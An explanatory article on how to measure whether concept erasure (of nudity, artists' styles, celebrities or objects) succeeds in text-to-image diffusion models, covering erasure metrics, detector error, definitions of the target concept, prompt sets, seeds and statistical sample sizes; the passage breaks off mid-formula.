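# Measuring the success of concept erasure in image generation

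## What concept erasure is and what a test of it has to show

Concept erasure means changing a trained image generator, or the procedure that samples images from it, so that it stops producing a chosen target concept but keeps its other abilities. The target concept can be nudity, an artist's style, a named person, a brand's logo or an ordinary object such as a church. Developers train these generators on vast collections of captioned images scraped from the web, so the finished models can reproduce copyrighted styles, private faces and explicit material. Wei, Nakashima and Garcia point out in *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark of erasure methods, that retraining from scratch whenever a problem surfaces would cost too much. Researchers therefore alter the finished model, called the base model, to produce an erased model.

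### From a prompt and noise to an image

Most erasure research uses Stable Diffusion, a family of openly released text-to-image models, particularly version 1.4. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes three parts: a text encoder that turns the prompt into vectors, a denoiser that works on a compressed version of the image called the latent, and a decoder that expands the finished latent into pixels.

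The denoiser is a network trained to predict the random noise that developers add to the latents of real images, using each image's caption as an additional input. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise determined by a number called the seed. At each of a few dozen steps, the denoiser estimates the noise and the sampler removes some of it. The prompt enters at every step through the cross-attention layers, which connect its words to parts of the emerging image.

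At each step the sampler actually obtains two noise estimates, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\text{estimate} = \epsilon_{\text{no prompt}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{no prompt}})$$

A weight *w* above 1 pushes the image more strongly towards the prompt. Several erasure methods use this technique, called classifier-free guidance, in the opposite direction.

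Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux replace the older U-Net denoiser with a transformer and use flow matching. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) explains that flow matching directly learns which way to move a sample on its path from noise to image. Researchers have begun to adapt erasure to these models. In both the older and newer designs, a new seed gives a new image, so for any prompt a model has some probability of showing the target concept. A single image without the concept gives little information about that probability.

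### Three ways to erase

Fine-tuning methods erase a concept by training the model further. ESD, the best known, trains the denoiser so that its noise estimate for the target concept points away from that concept, the reverse of what guidance normally does.

Closed-form methods compute new weights from a formula instead of training the model. UCE solves for cross-attention weights that make the model treat the target's name like a harmless phrase while changing a list of protected concepts as little as possible. RECE repeats this kind of edit, each time searching for inputs that would still bring the concept back. MACE combines a closed-form edit with small trained add-ons for each concept, according to *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026).

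Sampling-time methods do not change the model's weights. SLD (safe latent diffusion), for example, subtracts a safety term from the noise estimate when the image appears to be developing unsafe content. The strength of this steering has to be tuned. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes how weak steering fails to remove the content and strong steering damages harmless parts of the picture.

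### Five questions behind "is it gone?"

The obvious test is to name the concept in a prompt and look for it in the images. According to *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026), early evaluations often consisted of little more than a few direct prompts and a coarse check of image quality on generic prompts.

A prompt can also imply the concept without naming it. Wei and colleagues erased 79 everyday objects and then prompted the models with either the object's name or a description that avoided it. After erasure with MACE, an image classifier judged the object absent from 98.6% of images when the prompt named it, but from only 70.5% when the prompt was a long description. Many methods mainly break the link between a word and a picture, so a description that avoids the word can still produce the object.

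Then there is deliberate search, in which someone uses an algorithm to find an input that makes the erased model produce the concept. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, ran ordinary prompts and two kinds of search on the same erased models, covering ten objects and three art styles. With UCE, a classifier recognised the target in 4.4% of images from ordinary prompts. An automated search over prompts raised the figure to 26.8%. Textual inversion, which optimises an artificial word vector instead of real words, raised it to 71.2%. (Papers usually report such results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that bring the concept back.)

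SLD doesn't change the model's weights, so the concept is still in them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that anyone who runs the model can switch such methods off with a small change to the code. For methods that do change the weights, Lu and colleagues distinguish avoidance, where the model is guided away from a concept it could still draw, from removal, where the concept itself has become improbable. In one of their tests, the base model carries out the first 5 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model does the rest. With UCE as the erasure method, the classifier still recognised the target in 42.7% of the resulting images, against 78.0% for the base model. This suggests that the erased weights retain some of the concept, but the first five steps had already put some information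 about the target into the latent, so the erased weights need not have supplied all of it.

Finally, a test has to show that the model can still generate everything else. A model that produced only plain grey images would pass every test described so far. Lu and colleagues included gradient ascent, a blunt form of fine-tuning that makes the model less likely to produce the target. It held up well against textual inversion (0.6%), but the classifier recognised unrelated concepts in only 52.2% of its images, compared with 75.0% for UCE. Erasure also tends to do more damage to concepts similar to the target. When Wei and colleagues erased objects with MACE, other objects picked at random still appeared in 91.6% of the images that should have shown them, but objects similar to the erased one appeared in only 79.4%. Both figures were about 94% for the base model. Researchers also use general measures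 such as CLIP score (how well an image matches its text) and FID (how far one set of images differs statistically from another). *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) argues that erasure figures should always be read alongside these measures.

### Erasure rate, relative erasure and the base model's figure

*Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sets two requirements for ideal erasure. When a prompt asks for the target concept, the erased model should not be able to produce any image that the base model could produce for that prompt. For any other prompt, its outputs should stay within the base model's range, or at least close to it. No one can inspect every possible image, so testers generate a sample and count the images in which a detector finds the target concept. A detector here is any automatic system that decides whether the concept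 appears in an image.

Two summaries of that count are common. The erasure rate is the share of the erased model's images in which the detector finds no target concept. Relative erasure compares the two models:

$$\text{relative erasure} = \frac{N_{\text{base}} - N_{\text{erased}}}{N_{\text{base}}}$$

Each *N* is the number of images that show the concept, and both models generate the same number of images from the same prompts. Terminology varies in ways that can mislead. For example, the "Erasure Success Rate" in Kim and Qi's survey counts images in which the concept is still present, so a lower figure is better.

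An erasure rate means very little without the base model's rate for comparison, because base models often fail to produce the concept even before erasure. I2P is a standard set of 4,703 real user prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. Chen and colleagues ran these prompts through unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 and had three people label each image. Only 15.52% showed nudity, so a method that did nothing would score an erasure rate of about 84%. In tests by Wei and colleagues, the base model scored even higher on prompts that described celebrities without naming them. Its erasure rate was 96.0% with short descriptions and 92.5% with long ones, because it could not identify the person from the description.

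In *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, Zhu (2026) compared members of all three families with the base model on two sets of prompts. The first set was four explicit requests for nudity, with 1,500 images per model, and the second was the 931 I2P prompts in the sexual category. The table gives both measures, calculated from the share of images that a nudity detector flagged.

| Model | Erasure rate, explicit prompts | Relative erasure, explicit prompts | Erasure rate, I2P | Relative erasure, I2P |
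|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 11.8% | – | 80.3% | – |
| RECE | 98.6% | 98% | 98.6% | 93% |
| ESD | 90.2% | 89% | 98.1% | 90% |
| UCE | 83.6% | 81% | 90.1% | 50% |
| SLD | 14.5% | 3% | 85.9% | 28% |

SLD's erasure rate on I2P is 85.9%, only 5.6 percentage points above the base model's 80.3%. When prompts explicitly request the concept, SLD at this setting barely differs from no erasure.

Relative erasure doesn't show how much there was to remove. A fall from 10 images to 1 and a fall from 900 to 90 are both 90%. The ratio is also unstable when the base count is small, and it can drop below zero. On prompts from the message board 4chan, Chen and colleagues measured −5.4% for one variant of ESD, meaning that slightly more images were unsafe after the erasure than before it. Reporting the base model's count next to the ratio lets readers see when the ratio may be unstable.

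### What detector errors do to the result

All of these figures depend on a detector, and detectors make mistakes. Recall is how often the detector flags an image that shows the concept. The false-positive rate is how often it flags an image that doesn't. Precision is the share of flagged images that actually show the concept.

Suppose a share *t* of a model's images truly shows the concept. The detector flags a fraction of those equal to its recall, *r*, which contributes *r* × *t* to the measured rate. It also flags a fraction *f*, the false-positive rate, of the remaining 1 − *t*. The measured rate is the sum:

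$$m = r\,t + f\,(1 - t)$$

If *f* were zero and *r* were the same for both models, recall would cancel out of relative erasure, so even a detector that missed half the cases would give the right ratio. False positives do not cancel, because they add almost the same amount to both counts and so increase the smaller one by a larger proportion.

In an invented example, a detector has 60% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, and erasure cuts the true share of images containing the concept from 50% to 10%, a reduction of 80%.

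- For the base model the measured rate is 0.60 × 50% + 0.02 × 50% = 31%.
- For the erased model it is 0.60 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 7.8%.

The measured reduction is 75%, slightly less than the true 80%. The same detector does far worse with a rarer concept. If the true rate fell from 5% to 1%, also an 80% reduction, the measured rate would fall from 4.9% to about 2.6%, a reduction of only 47%. Precision also drops as the concept becomes rarer. In the main example, about 97% of the images flagged from the base model contain the concept, but only 77% of those flagged from the erased model do. A detector validated on a set of images where the concept is common can therefore look better than it is for measuring erasure.

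Now suppose that the erased model's images have warped bodies or strange textures, and that the detector's recall on them drops to 30%. The measured rate becomes 0.30 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 4.8%, and the measured reduction rises to 85%, although the true rate is still 10%. The error now makes the method look more effective than it is, and finding it requires checking the detector against human labels on the erased model's own images.

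Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction that statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$t = \frac{m - f}{r - f}$$

Zhu applied this correction to the explicit-prompt results, assuming recall between 90% and 98% and a false positive rate between 1% and 5%. UCE's measured 16.4% became a range of 12.3% to 17.3%. RECE's 1.4% became 0% to 0.45%, so most or all of its detections could be false alarms. The order of the methods stayed the same, but the calculation assumes that the detector errs equally often on every model's images, which is not true in the invented example. Correcting the 4.8% there with the base model's 60% recall would leave the estimated true rate at 4.8% and raise the estimated reduction from 85% to 90%, further from the real 80%.

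Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem with language models that grade other models' answers. In simulations, correcting two models' scores with one shared set of error rates made the comparison more biased than using the raw scores when the judge's accuracy differed enough between the models. On a real set of exam questions, one such comparison ranked the weaker model higher with high confidence. Estimating the error rates separately for each model fixes this, but it requires human labels for each model's answers.

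The choice of detector can change the measured erasure. When Zhu rescored the explicit-prompt images with a second detector, UCE's relative erasure fell from 81% to 54%, while ESD's rose from 89% to 92%. Part of the difference may come from how each detector defines nudity rather than from error, because the first detects exposed body parts and the second classifies the image as a whole. Neither detector's recall or false-positive rate is defined until someone decides which images count as nudity.

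## Deciding what counts as the concept

For every target, not only nudity, researchers must decide which images count as showing it and what the model should draw in its place. The first decision determines the erasure rate. The second determines what counts as damage, because a prompt that includes the target usually includes other things too. Papers often take both decisions from earlier work.

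### Four kinds of target

Liu and colleagues sort targets by two properties. A target is global if it fills all or nearly all of the picture, and local if it fills only part of it. It is concrete if it is a physical thing, and abstract if it is a style, a state or a quality. For each combination, they describe what an ideal erased model would produce.

| Kind of target | Example | Expected output |
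|---|---|---|
| Global, abstract | Van Gogh's style, in a picture of a man walking through wheat fields | The same scene, realistic or in another style |
| Global, concrete | Blue oceans | A solid colour or random noise |
| Local, abstract | Nudity, in a beach scene | A clothed girl playing on the beach |
| Local, concrete | A red apple on a table | The table without the apple, or with another object on it |

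Liu and colleagues dismiss two outputs as trivial for every kind of target: a refusal message, and a picture that replaces the target with something arbitrary and unrelated. A blank image is usually trivial too, because it loses the man and the wheat field along with the style. It is not trivial when the target is the ocean, because that prompt asks for nothing else. If the prompt had also mentioned a ship, the ship should remain against a different background.

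A model has a 100% erasure rate for Van Gogh's style whether all its outputs are black squares, refusals or realistic wheat fields. Checking for the expected output therefore requires a second measure suited to the target. For nudity, Liu and colleagues run a person detector on the erased model's images to check whether they still contain people.

The right check also depends on how closely an abstract target is tied to its subject. Nudity normally belongs to a person, so a model that has erased it has to add clothes. Whiteness is only loosely tied to dogs, so a model that has erased "white dog" should change the colour of the fur and keep the rest of the dog the same. A dog of another colour is then a success, though it would be a failure if the target were "dog".

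Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme does not draw sharp boundaries. An ocean can fill one picture and be a thin strip in another, so they suggest a threshold for how much of the canvas it occupies. They treat a style as something applied to a real scene, which they call a simplification. For objects, it is hard to say which features make a building a church, and therefore how small a change would be enough to remove the concept.

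### Choosing a replacement

Many erasure methods need a replacement concept, usually called an anchor, before they can run at all. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELECT*, describe this family with one objective, which in simplified notation is

$$\min_{\text{new}}\; D\big(f_{\text{new}}(\text{target}),\, f_{\text{base}}(\text{anchor})\big) + \lambda\, D\big(f_{\text{new}}(\text{others}),\, f_{\text{base}}(\text{others})\big)$$

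Here *f* is the model's behaviour for a given prompt and *D* measures how far two behaviours differ. The first term makes the new model respond to the target as the base model responds to the anchor. The second keeps its behaviour on a list of other concepts unchanged, and λ sets the weight of this term. The developer sets the intended boundary of the erasure by choosing the target wording, the anchor and the list.

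Anchors are typically generic. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) uses "person" for celebrities, "dressed person" for nudity, "cartoon" for Mickey Mouse and "cat" for Grumpy Cat, a cat known from internet memes. For objects, *Differential Vector Erasure* uses the broader category if there is a clear one, and otherwise a distinctly different concept of the same kind.

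The choice of anchor can matter as much as the erasure method. Zhang and colleagues erased nine objects with a single closed-form method and varied the anchor. CLIP still recognised the target in 45.9% of images when the anchor was an empty text, in 35.6% when it was a general word such as "sky" or "ground", and in 0.5% when it was a sibling, meaning a different member of the same category. The sibling version also protected a list of neighbouring concepts, so the anchor was not the only difference. Results also varied widely between targets. With a general anchor, CLIP recognised a cat in 92% of images after "cat" was erased, but a pig in only 0.5% after "pig" was erased.

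Zhang and colleagues then compared five types of anchor on ten concepts, keeping everything else fixed. Anchors that overlapped with the target removed the least of it and did little damage to other concepts. Unrelated anchors removed more of the target but did the most damage. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Redirecting a concept to a synonym barely changes other concepts but erases the target poorly. Redirecting it to a close relative, such as English springer to Clumber spaniel, preserves other concepts best.

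An empty prompt is also a choice of anchor, and in *UnHype* (2026) erasing objects towards one produced strange textures. Erasing them towards a broader category, such as "electronic device" for a cassette player, produced well-formed pictures. If an anchor is made by deleting the offending word from a prompt, the remaining words may still suggest the target. *TEA* (2026), which uses anchors only to mark the safe side of a boundary, gives the example "a woman taking a bath". When its anchors came from deletion instead of safe substitutes such as robes or swimwear, the attack success rate on one benchmark rose from 1.2% to 4.0%.

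When two papers give their methods different anchors, a gap between their scores may therefore come partly from the anchors.

### Categories, artists and characters

Most methods receive the target as a word, which can cover many narrower concepts. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha et al., 2025), a benchmark covering six methods, defines the target broadly. It arranges everyday objects in a tree and requires the target and everything below it to disappear, so erasing "vehicle" should also remove cars and red cars.

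None of the six methods that Saha and colleagues tested came close to erasing a concept along with its specific kinds. After UCE had erased "vehicle", they prompted for particular vehicles, and CLIP still classified 94.2% of the images as vehicles, against 95.7% for the base model. In another example, models edited with each of the six methods stopped drawing food when prompted with the word "food" but still drew a large pizza when prompted for one. That erasure worked if the target is the model's response to the word "food", but failed if the target is food itself. The second reading is closer to what anyone asking for such an erasure would mean, since a pizza is food even when the prompt doesn't use that word.

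A tree doesn't settle every case, though. The benchmark's prompts combine objects with materials, so "small red wooden car" counts as a car, although many people would call the result a toy. The definition also keeps "vehicle" on the list of things to preserve when the target is "car", although a car is an obvious way to draw a vehicle. A broad definition is also hard to enforce. When Saha and colleagues erased "couch" and all 63 of its variants by size, colour and material at once, the models still produced couches. Erasing the variants one after another worked better.

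When the target is a person, the concept also has to include descriptions of them, such as "the first Black U.S. president" for Barack Obama. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses that example and proposes representing a target by many prompts in varied contexts instead of one keyword. This covers more of the concept, but someone still has to decide which prompts to include.

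Artistic styles have no agreed tree. Liu and colleagues list Van Gogh, Monet, Cubism and Realism together as art styles, although two are painters and two are movements. If the target is Van Gogh, their scheme accepts the wheat field in another artist's style, which would include another Post-Impressionist's, but that picture is a failure if the target is Post-Impressionism. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) erased Van Gogh with Post-Impressionism as the anchor, to test whether this choice would protect related styles. Since Van Gogh was a Post-Impressionist, a successful redirection could still produce pictures that a style classifier attributes to him.

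Fictional characters raise the same problem, with legal consequences. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) uses Spiderman as an example. A developer could delete every copyrighted image of the character from the training data and retrain, but photographs of people in Halloween costumes would remain. Deleting everything about spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue would remove far more than anyone wanted. Researchers often treat a model retrained without the target as the ideal for erasure, but building that model requires the same decision about where the target ends. The paper also describes CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on Creative Commons images. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because people had shared their own photographs from places such as Disney World.

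### Which images are unsafe?

"Unsafe content" is harder to define than an object, because people disagree about the same picture. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, recruited 637 raters, spread evenly over 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, to judge 1,000 generated images together with their prompts. Agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The probability that a randomly chosen woman gave a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man was 0.55, and the probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference.

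Rastogi and colleagues deliberately picked images on which trained safety raters were split, so agreement on ordinary images is probably higher. The differences between groups are modest, which suggests that much of the disagreement is between individuals. Group differences can still be extreme for a single picture. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) shows an image generated from the prompt "A person with schizophrenia" that raters from some groups considered mostly harmless and raters from others considered completely harmful.

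Someone has to choose which body parts count as nudity, even though the concept looks more objective because a detector can label the parts it finds. Liu and colleagues note that which parts are sensitive depends on culture, religion and social custom.

### Counting body parts

NudeNet, the detector that most nudity tests use, marks and labels exposed body parts. *ScaleErasure* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports its count for each part in images generated from the 931 sexual prompts in I2P. The paper's total covers nine classes: armpits, bellies, feet, buttocks, female and male breasts, female and male genitalia, and the anus. The table below compares that total with a narrower one, which adds up only the paper's counts for buttocks, female breasts, genitalia and the anus.

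| Model | All nine classes | Change | Narrow count | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1,042 | – | 303 | – |
| ESD (one variant) | 296 | −72% | 82 | −73% |
| RECE | 549 | −47% | 278 | −8% |
| UCE | 646 | −38% | 345 | +14% |
| SLD (medium strength) | 744 | −29% | 201 | −34% |

Counting only the narrow set of classes instead of the full set makes almost no difference to ESD's result. It turns UCE's reduction into an increase and shrinks RECE's reduction from 47% to 8%. SLD ranks last on the full set but ahead of both UCE and RECE on the narrow one.

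Most of this is due to armpits, which make up 485 of the base model's 1,042 detections. UCE reduced total detections by 396, and armpits account for 381 of that drop, falling to 104. Detections of female breasts rose from 283 to 303, and those of genitalia from 3 to 22. Adding male breasts to the narrow count gives the six classes that Liu and colleagues describe as the common setting. This changes the results little, with the count rising by 8% under UCE and falling by 11% under RECE.

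The increase for UCE should be read cautiously, because one picture can add several body parts to the count and another set of seeds might give a different result. It is safer to conclude that UCE removed little of what most people would call nudity than that it added any. Wang and colleagues used Infinity-2B, an autoregressive model, which predicts an image at successively higher resolutions instead of removing noise from it. They had to adapt UCE, RECE, ESD and SLD, all designed for diffusion models, so the figures are weak evidence of how these methods perform on Stable Diffusion. The choice of which body parts to count would still affect the totals for any generator.

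The full count can also penalize the output that Liu and colleagues want. A clothed girl on a beach may well have bare arms and feet, and NudeNet could flag her armpits and feet. A model that draws the right picture could then score worse than one that draws no people.

The wording of the replacement concept also affects the count. Wang and colleagues' method steers images towards a safe concept. NudeNet found 215 exposed body parts when that concept was "a fully clothed person" and 168 when it was "a modestly dressed person". The second count is 22% lower, though Wang and colleagues describe the results as comparable.

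### Who pays for a broad or a narrow boundary

The argument for a broad boundary is that a narrow one can fail the people the erasure was supposed to protect, who usually have no say in how researchers define the target. Someone who doesn't want a model to produce pictures of them gains little if prompts with their name stop working but a description still produces their likeness. Artists and studios have the same complaint about close imitations, and Bogen and colleagues note that suppressing copies of one image of Mickey Mouse may not suppress copies of another.

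A broad boundary moves the harm to other users and to bystanders. Blocking anything too similar to Mickey Mouse might also block other cartoon mice, which infringe nobody's rights. It would also block parody and criticism, which US copyright law often permits and which, according to Bogen and colleagues, no unlearning method can tell apart from infringement. People who ask for a similar style or object may also get worse pictures. Requests to delete a person's photographs from training data raise the related question of whether to include family pictures, or pictures where the person is only in the background.

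The purpose of the erasure should determine what counts as the concept. For a named person, a recognisable likeness is harmful whatever prompt produced it, so it makes sense to test a broad range of prompts. For nudity, the case for counting armpits and feet is weak, at least where custom allows people to show them. There, removing them is better treated as possible damage than as success. Publishing counts for each class, as Wang and colleagues did, lets readers who use a different definition recalculate the result.

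## Ordinary prompt sets, seeds and sample sizes

Most papers take their test prompts from the same few sets. An erasure rate is an average over prompts and seeds, so using different prompts or seeds can change the result for the same model.

### The standard sets

I2P is the usual prompt set for nudity and other unsafe content. Its 4,703 prompts cover several kinds of inappropriate material, so papers on nudity often use only the 931 in the sexual category. Testers typically generate one image per prompt for each model.

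For objects and styles, testers usually fill in a template such as "a photo of X" and vary the seed. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) generated 500 images of each erased object and 500 of each of nine other objects to check retention. Templates also work for nudity. Zhu's four explicit prompts were of this kind, for example "a photo of a nude person". Generating 1,500 images by rotating through the four prompts gives 375 images from each.

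Retention tests mostly use captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with written descriptions. Papers use between 1,000 and 30,000 captions, usually with one image for each. Chen and colleagues and Komaei Koma and colleagues both used 10,000. Small sets are a particular problem for FID. Zhu computed it on 512 images from 32 unrelated prompts and warns that its absolute value is biased at that size. COCO captions are also rarely close to the target concept, so Komaei Koma and colleagues added prompts with the explicit term removed, changing "a nude person" to "a person".

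Sampler settings vary between papers. Zhu used 25 denoising steps and a guidance weight of 7.5, while Chen and colleagues used 40 steps. Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026) used four steps with guidance switched off in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, which tested models retrained to produce an image in very few steps. Even with identical settings, results differed between generators. On I2P, UCE cut the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet found by 85% in one of these few-step models (from 744 to 112) and by 53% in another (from 308 to 146).

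### Toxic prompts and unsafe images

Chen and colleagues used I2P and three other prompt sets to check whether the most offensive prompts make the hardest test. They scored each prompt's toxicity from 0 to 1 with Google's Perspective API and compared the scores with their annotators' labels for the base model's images. An image counted as unsafe if it showed nudity, violence or horror.

| Prompt set | Prompts | Images per prompt | Prompts scoring 0.5 or more | Images with nudity | Unsafe images |
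|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 4,703 | 1 | 1.5% | 15.5% | 41.0% |
| 4chan | 500 | 3 | 100% | 15.0% | 23.1% |
| Lexica | 404 | 3 | 1.2% | 13.8% | 54.4% |
| Template | 30 | 20 | 10.5% | 27.3% | 75.8% |

The 4chan prompts were by far the most toxic, all scoring above 0.8, yet they produced the fewest unsafe images. Many express an opinion and describe nothing a model could draw. Across all four sets, about a quarter of the images from highly toxic prompts were unsafe, compared with nearly half of those from milder prompts. That comparison mostly reflects the 4chan prompts, which produced about 1,500 of the 1,650 images in the highly toxic group. Still, it shows that a toxicity score is a poor way to choose test prompts, and that a filter on offensive words would miss much of the unsafe output.

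I2P's category labels are also only a rough guide. Chen and colleagues found significant inconsistencies in them and replaced them. Zhu's detector flagged 19.7% of the base model's images from the 931 sexual prompts, not much more than the 15.5% that Chen and colleagues' annotators labelled as nudity across the whole set. The comparison is loose because one figure comes from a detector and the other from people.

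### The same method on different prompts

In Zhu's results, SLD's measured success depended heavily on the prompt set. The detector flagged 14.1% of SLD's images on I2P but 85.5% on the explicit prompts, compared with 1.4% of RECE's images on both. Someone who saw only the I2P results might think SLD is a weaker but usable alternative to RECE.

Part of SLD's sixfold increase comes from the prompts, since the base model's rate also rose, but SLD's relative erasure also fell. Zhu suggests that SLD works best on prompts similar to those it was tuned on, and the same researchers created SLD and I2P. Zhu's separate measurement inside the model also suggests that SLD leaves the concept almost intact.

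This result applies to SLD at one strength. Chen and colleagues tested SLD at several strengths on all four of their prompt sets, using each method to erase nudity, violence and horror together. They used a vision-language model to judge the images, and the table shows relative erasure.

| Method | I2P | 4chan | Lexica | Template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD, medium strength | 60% | 69% | 49% | 47% |
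| SLD, maximum strength | 92% | 97% | 86% | 92% |
| MACE | 33% | 10% | 37% | 67% |
| UCE | 23% | 26% | 30% | 36% |

At maximum strength, SLD did well on every set, including the Template prompts, which contain explicit phrases, but it also damaged unrelated images more. MACE's results varied the most. It was far behind medium-strength SLD on I2P but 20 points ahead on Template, so a paper that used only one of these sets could have ranked either method higher. These are all ordinary prompts, and prompts that describe the concept indirectly or come from a deliberate search can produce larger differences.

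### New seeds for the same prompts

Many tests generate one image per prompt from a fixed seed. To find out what this misses, Komaei Koma and colleagues ran each of 200 nudity prompts from the Six-CD benchmark once with the benchmark's fixed seed (200 images per model) and then with 20 random seeds (4,000 images per model). The table shows how many images NudeNet flagged. ACE and Receler are two further fine-tuning methods.

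| Model | Flagged, one seed | Flagged, 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 137 of 200 (68.5%) | 2,700 of 4,000 (67.5%) |
| UCE | 35 (17.5%) | 686 (17.2%) |
| ACE | 11 (5.5%) | 227 (5.7%) |
| ESD | 9 (4.5%) | 212 (5.3%) |
| Receler | 7 (3.5%) | 251 (6.3%) |

The second test had 20 times as many images as the first, which accounts for much of the rise from 7 failures to 251. Most models' failure rates barely changed. The exception was Receler, which went from the best of the three strongest methods to the worst, although the gaps between them are small in both tests.

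The fixed seed was much less reliable for individual prompts. Using a different nudity classifier this time, Komaei Koma and colleagues took the prompts that had passed with the fixed seed and counted how often other seeds produced nudity. Other seeds did so 4% of the time for ACE, 7% for ESD, 12% for Receler, 22% for MACE and 25% for UCE. They call this pattern "probabilistic forgetting" and propose a training method to reduce it.

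It also happens with the base model, where the figure was 70%, because a prompt that usually produces nudity will sometimes fail to. One clean image therefore does not show that a prompt is safe, especially when users can try again. If a prompt produces nudity 5% of the time, the chance of at least one such image in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

### What a count says about the true rate

Receler's 7 flagged images out of 200 are a sample from the very large number of images it could have produced. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. The exact binomial version, called the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses the binomial distribution directly instead of approximating it with a bell curve, which works badly when the count is small. For *k* flagged images out of *N*, the two ends of the 95% interval solve

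$$\Pr(X \ge k \mid p_{\text{low}}) = 0.025, \qquad \Pr(X \le k \mid p_{\text{high}}) = 0.025$$

where *X* is the number of flagged images in a new sample of *N*. If the true rate were below the lower end, a count as high as *k* would be very unlikely, and if it were above the upper end, so would a count as low as *k*.

The interval for Receler's 7 of 200 runs from 1.4% to 7.1%, and for ESD's 9 of 200 from 2.1% to 8.4%. The single-seed test therefore gives almost no information about which of the two is better. Receler's later result of 6.3% also lies inside the interval from its first 200 images.

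Zhu reports exact confidence intervals for every model, and few other results in this section include them. On the 931 sexual I2P prompts, the interval is 0.7% to 2.4% for RECE and 1.2% to 3.0% for ESD. The two models differ by only five images, with 13 for RECE and 18 for ESD.

Comparing intervals by eye can also miss a significant difference, because two intervals can overlap even when the rates differ significantly. On explicit prompts, SLD's interval (83.7% to 87.3%) overlaps the base model's (86.5% to 89.8%), and Zhu calls the two rates statistically indistinguishable. But a standard test of the difference, treating all images as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.03, so SLD probably had an effect on these prompts. The difference was under three percentage points, which is too small to be useful.

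Relative erasure is less certain than either of the two rates used to calculate it, because it combines the errors of both. On I2P, UCE had about 92 flagged images and the base model had 183, so UCE's relative erasure was 50%. Its 95% interval is 37% to 60%, using the usual approximation for a ratio of two rates. SLD's relative erasure was 28%, with an interval of 12% to 42%.

### When the count is zero

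A test with no failures does not prove that the true rate is zero. If the rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures in *N* independent images is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

$$p \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 200 images, zero failures are compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%.

RECE produced no recognisable golf balls in 1,500 images in Zhu's tests, so the 95% upper limit on its true rate is 0.2%. (The two-sided exact interval extends to 0.25% because it allows only 2.5% on each side.) At a rate of 0.2%, a service that generated a million images from such prompts would produce about 2,000 with recognisable golf balls.

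Many published scores of zero come from far fewer images. Patel and colleagues erased two celebrities, and most of the methods they compared scored 0% on the target in at least one test. The non-zero target scores are all multiples of 1/64, which implies 64 images per target. If none of 64 images shows the target, the true rate could still be nearly 5%.

### How many images a 1% difference needs

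Papers often rank methods whose erasure rates differ by about one percentage point. To detect a difference between true rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs roughly

$$N = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent images. The answer depends heavily on how common failures are.

| True failure rates | Images needed per method |
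|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 5% and 6% | 8,200 |
| 15% and 16% | 20,600 |
| 50% and 51% | 39,200 |

The full I2P set, with one image per prompt, is large enough for the first row but not for the others. The 4,000 images in the 20-seed test are too few to reliably distinguish ESD's 5.3% from Receler's 6.3%. Treating the images as independent gives a p-value of about 0.06.

Testers need fewer images if they give both models the same prompts and seeds and compare the images in pairs. The comparison then depends only on pairs in which one model fails and the other doesn't. If 3% of pairs differ in this way, detecting a one-percentage-point difference in failure rate takes about 2,400 pairs, whatever the two failure rates are. The reduction is largest when the models tend to fail on the same prompts and seeds.

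### Images that share a prompt

All these calculations assume that images are independent, but images from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. Komaei Koma and colleagues' results for ESD suggest how strong this tendency is. With the same classifier as in their re-emergence test, ESD failed on 28 of the 200 prompts at the fixed seed and on 510 of the 4,000 images from random seeds. The prompts that had passed at the fixed seed failed 7% of the time with other seeds. If those seeds were the same 20 per prompt that produced the 4,000 images, the 28 prompts that had failed at the fixed seed produced the remaining failures, a rate of about 48%.

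The gap between 48% and 7% implies a correlation of roughly 0.41 between two images from the same prompt. Survey statisticians use a standard formula to work out how many independent images such a sample is worth:

$$N_{\text{effective}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

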